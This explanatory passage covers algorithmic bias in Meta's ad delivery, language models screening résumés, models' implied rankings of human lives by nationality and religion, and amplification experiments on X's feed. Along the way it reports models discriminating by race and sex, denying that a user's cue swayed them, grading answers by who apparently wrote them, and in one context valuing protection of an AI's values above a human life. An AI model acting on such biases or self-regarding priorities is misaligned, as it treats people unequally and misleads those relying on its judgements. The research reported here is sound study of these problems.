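In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to even out the delivery of housing ads. It later extended the system to job and credit ads. The settlement specifies a baseline, the "eligible ratio": each group's share of all the ad views that people in the target audience received in the previous 30 days. It then defines an ad's variance as

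variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the delivery ratio is the group's share of views of that ad. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and the ad's views are 40 per cent male and 60 per cent female, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep the variance by sex below 10 per cent in 91.7 per cent of cases. Its software does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular users.

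In 2025 Imana and colleagues tested the remedy by running the same ads with and without it. It reduced variance, but the same budget reached fewer people. They also criticised the measure because it counts views rather than the number of people who see the ad. If 1,000 men see a job ad once and 100 women see it ten times each, the views are perfectly balanced even though most of the women in the audience never saw the ad.

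European authorities have since ruled on Facebook's job ads. The campaign group Global Witness paid to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral words and pictures, according to Anadolu Ajansı's interview with a lawyer for one of the complainants, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). Facebook showed the mechanic jobs mostly to men and the preschool teaching jobs mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by the American broadcaster KVIA.

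On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, 2025). The institute classed this as indirect discrimination, which requires no intent to treat women differently. Outsiders' tests could not reveal how the algorithm made its choices, but Meta had to account for the pattern and, in the institute's view, failed to show that it was not discriminating. France's rights ombudsman reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Meta rejected that ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

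### Language models as recruiters

Matched tests are easier to run on language models, because a researcher can change a word in a document and resubmit it thousands of times. In an influential early test, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared models' responses to African American English and Standard American English. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the results: the models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and telling the models to be fair only hid the bias on the surface.

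Most later studies change names. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a candidate a phone interview. They used 6,006 real American job postings and 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so its acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named candidates.

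Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models behave acceptably, reversed the earlier preference. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. A model's age also isn't the only factor, since a small Llama model from Meta had the largest preference for Black names and a bigger one from the same year had almost none.

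### Why the direction changes

Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men. This and other studies don't fit a simple pattern in which old models favour white men and new ones reverse it. The wording of the test, the language and the kind of answer can all affect the results.

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, compared stating a person's background outright with implying it through a name. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 70 requests, such as loan or visa applications, and varied the applicant's background, sex and age. Both models favoured women and African Americans when the text stated sex and background. For GPT-4o in English, the words "African-American" raised the odds of a "yes" by about 39 per cent compared with "European-American", while a name implying the same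 background raised them by about 17 per cent. GPT-3.5's preference for African Americans was no longer significant when English prompts gave only a name, so its preferences depended partly on how the researchers signalled race. The tasks also differed from those of Gao and colleagues.

GPT-3.5 was less likely to approve people described as Turkish than European Americans, so the preference did not extend to every minority. People aged 25 also did better than people aged 65 in nearly every version of the test.

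The language of the prompts affected the size of the gaps more than their direction. The largest gap was in GPT-4o's answers to Dutch prompts, where African Americans had a 19.48-point advantage over European Americans. But this figure excludes the 60 requests for which the model was nearly certain of its answer. Across all 70 requests, the advantage was 3.7 points. Huijzer and Chen found almost no differences between groups when the models summarised the same requests instead of deciding them.

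Salary estimates can favour men even if interview decisions favour women, so an employer who checked only the interview decisions would miss the difference. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions.

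### Adding the details of a real job

Developers and employers often instruct models not to discriminate, and in simple tests this works. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the instruction can stop working when the prompt includes realistic hiring details. They added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

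Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only "yes" or "no". Asking for written reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers added the 10 per cent rule. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted those statements.

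In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male candidates. Karvonen and Marks read the model's explanations for the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or sex had reversed the decision. None mentioned race or sex. A recruiter reading them one at a time would have seen ordinary remarks about experience and skills, and could have detected the bias only by running the same résumé again with the race or sex changed.

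Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models internally. While a language model reads a text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. They found the direction in which these lists differ, on average, between Black and white or male and female candidates, and moved every list to the midpoint along it:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list, u is the direction, v·u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, and most of the models lost little general ability. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot use it.

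### Asking a model and watching it choose

Names can't signal some attributes, such as political views. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, therefore compared a model's direct answers with the choices it made for invented characters. In the direct version, they told the model that someone had evacuated before a possible flood and asked which gender the person probably was, with "unknown" as an option. In the other, the model wrote 100 characters for each gender, ethnic group or political position and then decided whether each character would evacuate. For each of 12 combinations of attribute and situation, they subtracted the lowest group rate from the highest.

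GPT-4o showed a significant difference in only one combination when asked directly, but in 11 when it chose for the characters. For example, 99 of 100 Asian characters obeyed advice to stay away from a protest, and none of the Black or Native American characters did.

These results show how a model portrays people, not how it judges them. A model that associates Black people with protest might also treat a Black job applicant differently, but Li and colleagues did not test that. Their cases were also not closely matched, since the model wrote a new life story for each character. In the flood scenario, the differences by gender and ethnicity disappeared when the stories were left out or written without reference to the emergency.

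Li and colleagues found six differences between groups that several published studies supported, and GPT-4o's characters differed in the same direction each time. The researchers say they could not compare the sizes of these differences, so their evidence does not support their description of the differences between GPT-4o's characters as "markedly amplified" compared with real life.

### What else changes with the name

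Keita and colleagues' salary experiment shows how much a test can depend on changing only one thing. Their male and female résumés differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". To separate these, they took 300 résumés and tried every combination of male or female name and male or female description. For the ordinary recruiter, the estimates rose or fell by these amounts:

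| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions account for the whole male advantage, so the advantage isn't a response to the applicant's sex alone. An employer might still worry about it, because real referees describe men and women differently.

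A name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex. Testers can use many names so that the associations of one don't dominate the results. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names in eight groups and treats them as signals, not as anyone's true race or sex. Using many names doesn't help if most of the names in a group suggest the same social class.

A cue can also fail to convey what the tester intended. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group in their résumés, the models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time but the white versions only 8 per cent of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they answered that they couldn't tell. A comparison between "Black" and "white" résumés may therefore compare applicants identified as Black with applicants whose ethnic group is unknown.

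Karvonen and Marks found a way to check what a cue conveys. They removed candidates' names and added membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black college such as Howard or from a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Membership could also signal prestige or region, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the direction representing race inside the models, which they had derived from separate texts. This is good evidence that the models were responding largely to race, but obtaining it requires access to a model's internals.

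Real recruitment differs from all these tests in ways that could change the results. The models Gao and colleagues tested judged one candidate at a time and answered in one word, whereas an employer may ask for a ranked shortlist. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Adding a paragraph about company culture alone created an 11-point gap, so a result from a researcher's prompt is weak evidence of how a model would behave with an employer's prompt.

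Even a clean result can't show amplification without a human baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap with a 1.6-point gap in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, which would make the model more biased than employers. The 1.6-point figure is the gap within employers and occupations. Keita and colleagues give the overall gap in the same experiment as 2.1 points, which would make the model almost exactly as biased as employers. Percentage points can also mislead when callback rates differ, since a 2-point gap is a much larger relative disadvantage when one applicant in ten gets a call than when nine in ten do.

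## Asking language models to choose

A matched test shows whether changing one detail changes a decision, but not how a model weighs things that would never appear on the same form, such as a human life and a sum of money. To study that, researchers ask a model to choose between two outcomes, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and look for a ranking that would explain the choices. In this research, a "preference" is a pattern in the choices and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

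### From choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, asked which event each model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They generally repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick the same letter whatever it stands for.

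From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses it. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 84 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 98 per cent. If a model picks a horse over a kayak 84 per cent of the time, and an apartment over a horse equally often, then with equal spreads it should pick the apartment over the kayak 98 per cent of the time. Arbitrary answers would not fit such predictions. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triplets were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x.

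For outcomes that involve quantities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The logarithm means that going from 1 to 10 lives adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Take two invented countries, P and Q, with these curves for the number of people saved:

U(P) = 0.5 ln N + 1.20

U(Q) = 0.5 ln N + 0.05

Saving one person from P has a utility of 1.20, because ln 1 is 0. Saving N people from Q has the same utility when 0.5 ln N + 0.05 = 1.20. This gives ln N = 2.3, so the exchange rate is about ten lives in Q for one in P. When the two curves have the same slope a, the rate is e raised to the power (1.20 − 0.05) ÷ a for any number of lives.

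The rate therefore depends heavily on the slope, which measures how much the model's choices respond to the number of people. With a slope of 1, the same gap between the countries gives a rate of about 3 to 1, and with a slope of 0.25 it gives about 100 to 1. In all three cases the model would choose one person from P over one from Q equally often, about 79 per cent of the time if every σ is 1. An extreme exchange rate can come from a moderate preference between countries if the model's choices respond only weakly to how many people are at stake.

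### Lives ranked by country

By this calculation, GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist's life. The choices also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues write that the model may deny preferring any country's people when asked directly, but they give no figures for this.

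Models other than GPT-4o show the same pattern. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about this work on the forum LessWrong, the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. Xu, Zhu and Yan also found significant biases in all nine models they tested on dilemmas involving protected attributes, though the favoured groups varied with the model and the dilemma.

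Probably no developer wanted these rankings. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble each other, and suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether the models reproduce a ranking in that text or exaggerate it. The choices also don't show how people would answer, because language models simulated the "citizens" and politicians whose preferences appear in *Utility Engineering*.

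### The same dilemmas put to people

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set the best overall consequences against a moral rule, the models had a stronger omission bias than the people, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting.

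A second, preregistered study, with 490 participants according to an early abstract, confirmed the omission bias. Cheung and colleagues also report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague and someone who asks whether to keep quiet could therefore both be told "no" and receive opposite advice. The models amplified the omission bias found in people, but the human respondents didn't share the tendency to say "no", so that bias was not an amplification of theirs.

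Other comparisons with people also suggest that models exaggerate human preferences. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models broadly shared human priorities, such as saving people before pets, but tended to apply them more rigidly. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games and showed a stronger aversion to inequality than people have in similar experiments, though reframing the game changed the models' choices.

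A model could exaggerate a human preference by always giving the most common answer, like the classifier that always picks the likelier label. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model that always gave the majority's answer would also predict better than another person. If 70 per cent of people prefer the first life, it will agree with 70 per cent of them, while two people picked at random will agree only 58 per cent of the time.

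### When the model may decline to choose

The most direct criticism of the exchange rates is that the question gives the model no way to answer impartially. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare lives from the 11 countries in the original analysis, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking results largely from how the researchers asked the question.

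Mazeika and colleagues accounted for indifference without offering it as an answer. A model with no clear preference often picks "A" (or "B") regardless of which option has that label. Averaging over both orders turns this pattern into a 50–50 split, and it made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. If GPT-4o had treated all countries alike under forced choice, the method could have recorded that. The ranking was therefore not purely a product of the forced format, even if the model would never state it unprompted.

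A ten-to-one exchange rate implies that the ranking is more than a tie-breaker, even if it appears only when the model is forced to choose. A tie-breaker should matter only when the numbers of lives are equal, but in the example of P and Q, the model would still save one person from P over five from Q about 60 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't show how much a neutral option would change that figure.

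Letting models abstain can also make their choices more informative. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and compared each ranking with the model's decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the ranking task allowed "Equal Preference" or "Depends", models gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. The remaining preferences predicted the forced decisions much better. For a large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could abstain from the dilemmas as well, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below because so few decisions were left to compare. This suggests that models have some strong preferences, which forced-choice rankings mix with many weak or empty ones.

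### Rewording, nudges and longer answers

Tests of whether small changes in format alter models' choices have given conflicting results. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and inserted long software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about those choices could not be upheld.

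*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), a study of investment choices, helps to explain how both could happen. Twelve models chose between assets with different expected returns and risks. They ranked the assets fairly consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in every respect. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third asset that nobody should want, could change how strongly a model favoured that option. This is a serious problem for exchange rates, which depend on the strength of preferences. If the gap between P and Q halved, the rate would fall from about 10 to 1 to about 3 to 1, although P would still come first.

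Sentences that push towards one answer have larger effects. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested each question without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with the same cue favouring the other. One cue was a remark that the user would personally prefer to save a certain group. The three sets of questions covered which group of people to save, stereotypes (the BBQ set), and everyday dilemmas.

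| Questions | Average shift with a cue | Average shift on rerunning without one | Apparently neutral cases that a cue moved more easily one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 44% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 39% |
| Everyday dilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 9% |

An audit that looks for an even split can miss the asymmetry in the last column. A model may choose young and old people equally often, yet be swayed more easily by a user who favours the young. In the choices about whom to save, 18 per cent of the significant effects went against the cue, often when the model's output denied that the cue had any influence. When the models reasoned first, emotional appeals had less effect and worked examples had more.

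The task in which a question appears can change a model's choices, even when nobody is trying to influence them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on choices between 50 outcomes, presented both on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, because large differences in severity, such as that between nuclear war and a small debt, hold in all of them. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

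Choices about human lives were among the less stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked outcomes that saved or extended lives in seven world regions in nearly the same order in every context, but for a Qwen model, the correlation between the rankings in two of the contexts was only 0.42. Claude's choices about itself varied more. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven regions, but it did not do so for any region in the news, Reddit and plain versions.

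Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates in each context. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. These rates are ratios between two utilities, so they aren't comparable with the ten-to-one ratio of lives, which comes from fitted curves and could change by more between contexts. The experiment can't distinguish whether the shifts reflect changed preferences or the model's prediction of what a Reddit user would write. Either way, an operator who uses the model to write Reddit posts gets the shifted choices.

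In practice, models' answers are also much longer than a single letter. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred five small models' values from brief decisions about everyday dilemmas, and again from essays of 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated. Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because they scored the brief answers by which action the model chose and the essays by which arguments came first. But the values inferred from essays of different lengths also often differed, particularly on public controversies, even though all the essays were scored the same way.

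These results fit a coarse ranking that survives most changes, with finer distinctions that depend on the question. An artefact of forced choice would not predict 94 per cent of unseen choices or produce similar rankings in models from different companies, but a fixed value system would not lose so much of its detail when the model is writing a video script. GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life therefore describes the model under a particular kind of question, just as an amplification score describes an image model at a particular threshold.

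### From hypothetical choices to actual work

The rankings matter only if they affect what models do for users, and the clearest link so far is in the advice models give. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five leading models' preferences among 72 entities and, in separate conversations, asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the donation advice matched the stated preferences almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when the question involved entities they ranked low. However, advising on a donation is close to stating a preference, and the prompt told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own rankings.

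Preferences had much less effect on the quality of work. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed neither pattern. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that involved planning and using tools.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better for outcomes they rank high. They told models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality. Judges who didn't know the outcome compared pieces written for a high-ranked outcome with pieces written for a low-ranked one. Those written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable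 from chance. The test could detect differences, since pieces by models told to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Pieces written for plainly harmful outcomes were worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against pieces written with no sponsor. The quality of the writing therefore depended on whether the outcome was plainly harmful, but not on how the models ranked different lives, animals and policies.

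Some values do affect models' estimates and grades, which are harder for a user to check than an essay. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the answer was above a certain figure and to a bad cause if it was below. Other versions swapped the two causes. Most models' estimates shifted in the direction that favoured the good cause, even though the prompt asked for the most accurate figure.

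In a more realistic test, Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to grade. One model had written all the answers, but the labels attributed them to different models. The agents gave higher marks to answers attributed to more capable models. Anthropic's agent also graded answers attributed to an old Claude model above those attributed to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Many of the effects in the study were small, and none of its tests involved high-stakes decisions.

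Values can also enter when instructions leave something open. All twelve models in the investment study were risk-averse, but to different degrees. A client who asks for a sensible portfolio without specifying how much risk to take will therefore get a different portfolio depending on which company's model chooses it. Buchanan and Foster showed that a developer can train an open model to a chosen level of risk aversion, but the developer first has to realise that the model is already risk-averse to some degree.

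Even in a realistic task, a choice can reflect a belief instead of a value. A model that refuses a loan may assign a high probability to default, or it may treat a default as far worse than a missed customer. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues separate the two by asking a model for its decision and for the probability of each outcome. They then work out how bad each kind of error would have to be to justify the decision. The questions about lives saved don't include this check. They also end once the model answers, whereas a newer design in *Social Priors* (2026) makes the model carry out the task it picks and lets it opt out.

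The résumé tests are more direct evidence about decisions on people than any exchange rate is. The two sets of results point in a similar direction, since several recent models favoured Black candidates and the newer models in Zhou and Ackerman's study ranked African lives above European ones. Neither set of experiments tested whether the same models do both or whether the two patterns have a common cause.

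## Randomised experiments and audits of social media feeds

Researchers often have no baseline to compare the choices of a hiring model or chatbot with. Social media feeds are easier to study because several platforms can also show users posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. The chronological feed isn't neutral, but researchers can compare it with the algorithmic feed for the same person on the same day. X, formerly Twitter, offers both feeds side by side, and much of the best evidence comes from there.

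### What an engagement score rewards

X's main feed, "For You", combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers, ranked together by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. X published the weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them: a predicted like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, copying the link to share it elsewhere 20, and a complaint to X −234. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will react in that way, and a complaint is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one complaint cancels 468 likes.

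Take two invented posts, one explaining a tax bill and one insulting the other party:

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Tax post | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 6% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Complaint | −234 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| **Score** | | **0.073** | **0.157** |

The insult scores twice as high, although fewer people would like it and ten times as many would complain about it. The formula encodes the value that a post deserves attention if people are likely to react to it, and people often react to things that annoy them. Nothing in the formula refers to politics or manners.

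Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that a reply had a weight of 13.5, equal to 27 likes, in the weights Twitter released in 2023. A reply is now worth 10 likes. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts in the same feed, and can raise the scores of posts by little-known authors. These adjustments are more obviously judgements about who deserves an audience than the weights for replies and likes are.

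An engagement score also gives some users more influence than others. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, showed ranked lists of news articles to hundreds of people, who could click on an article and then "highlight" it, similar to liking it. People with more extreme views highlighted more. In the ranking formula, a click adds 1 to an article's popularity and a click with a highlight adds 1 + η, where η is the reward for highlighting. Suppose η is 100, the highest value they used, and extreme readers highlight one in five of the articles they click on, while moderate readers highlight one in twenty. An extreme reader's click then adds 21 on average, compared with 6 for a moderate reader's.

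In a second experiment, D'Ignazi and colleagues compared a neutral ranking with one that rewarded highlights and gave left, centre and right readers separate lists. People read more extreme articles under the second ranking, and left and right readers' choices were further apart. The experiment changed both features at once, so only the researchers' simulations can separate the two effects.

Li and Gao look for the problem in how the formula adds predicted reactions together, which lets enough likes make up for a lack of replies. In their data from the 2024 American election, among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of engagement with tweets linking to unreliable sources, compared with 46 per cent for reliable sources. In their simulation of the 2023 algorithm, changing the weights barely reduced the advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased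 it. Holding a tweet back until it was likely to attract enough replies and quotations worked better. However, this remedy treats a reply as a sign of thought, and the replies to the invented insult would probably not be thoughtful.

### Measuring amplification

A formula doesn't reveal which posts will benefit, because that depends on what people post and how others react. Researchers therefore compare the feeds:

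amplification ratio = share of a kind of post in the algorithmic feed ÷ its share in the comparison feed

Suppose 10 of the first 100 posts in someone's chronological feed are about crime, and 15 of the first 100 in the algorithmic feed. The amplification ratio is 1.5, which some researchers report as +50 per cent. A ratio of 1 means no amplification, and a ratio below 1 means the algorithmic feed has a smaller share of crime posts than the chronological feed.

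The algorithmic feed changes the pool of posts as well as their order. Suppose 60 of its 100 posts come from accounts the person follows, and 6 of those (10 per cent) are about crime, the same share as in the chronological feed. The other 40 come from strangers, and 9 of those (22.5 per cent) are about crime. All of the amplification then comes from adding strangers' posts, so the platform could not fix it by reordering posts from followed accounts. The overall ratio of 1.5 would be the same if the amplification came from reordering, so the ratio alone cannot identify the cause.

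Huszár and colleagues introduced the amplification ratio in 2022, in a study that Twitter ran with academics. When Twitter launched its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of users on the chronological feed, which made it possible to compare the feeds years later. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), the study covered about two million users and found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Random assignment makes the study strong evidence that the ranked feed caused the left-right difference, but it doesn't explain why.

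Milli and colleagues collected the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of the same 806 Americans at the same time in February 2023. The algorithmic feed contained more posts that were emotional or hostile to the other political side, and the political tweets it recommended tended to leave people feeling angry or sad. These were not necessarily the posts people said they preferred. The result weakens the defence that an engagement-based feed gives people what they want, though it relies on self-reports, and people may describe their tastes as more high-minded than they are.

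### Switching the algorithm off

A feed can amplify a kind of post without changing users' views. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not detectably change. Related experiments with Meta that removed reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertising also found no effect on polarisation.

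Almost everyone in the experiment had already used a ranked feed for years. If the ranking had changed their views or whom they followed, switching it off for a few months might not undo the change. The experiment therefore does not show that feed algorithms have little political influence, although many people took it to mean that.

### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, they recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation, and asked which feed they normally used. About a quarter used the chronological feed and the rest used the algorithmic one, which was the default. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about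 seven weeks. Within each starting group, they compared people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to keep their usual one. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 1,200 had started on the chronological feed.

| Change compared with people who kept their feed, in percentage points | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
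| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching on were statistically significant, but none from switching off were. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation).

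Switching off had no detectable effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out a full reversal of the effect of switching on. Switching on moved a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, so a full reversal would have moved it by about −0.12. Switching off moved it by +0.02, and this estimate is more precise because the group was three times as large.

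About 600 to 800 people also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed to 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. The largest political change was in the source of posts. The share from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

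The conservative share of political posts rose among both Democrats and other users, but the apparent size of the increase depends on the measure. Among Democrats, the share rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, an amplification ratio of 1.7. Among Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent, a ratio of 1.03. Yet attitudes seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably, but the pattern suggests that a high amplification ratio doesn't imply a large effect on opinion.

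### Why switching off may change so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference between the two experiments comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed introduces users to conservative activists, and some users follow them. When those users return to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone they follow.

To check this, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds after the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one for seven weeks had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not switched. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on this measure.

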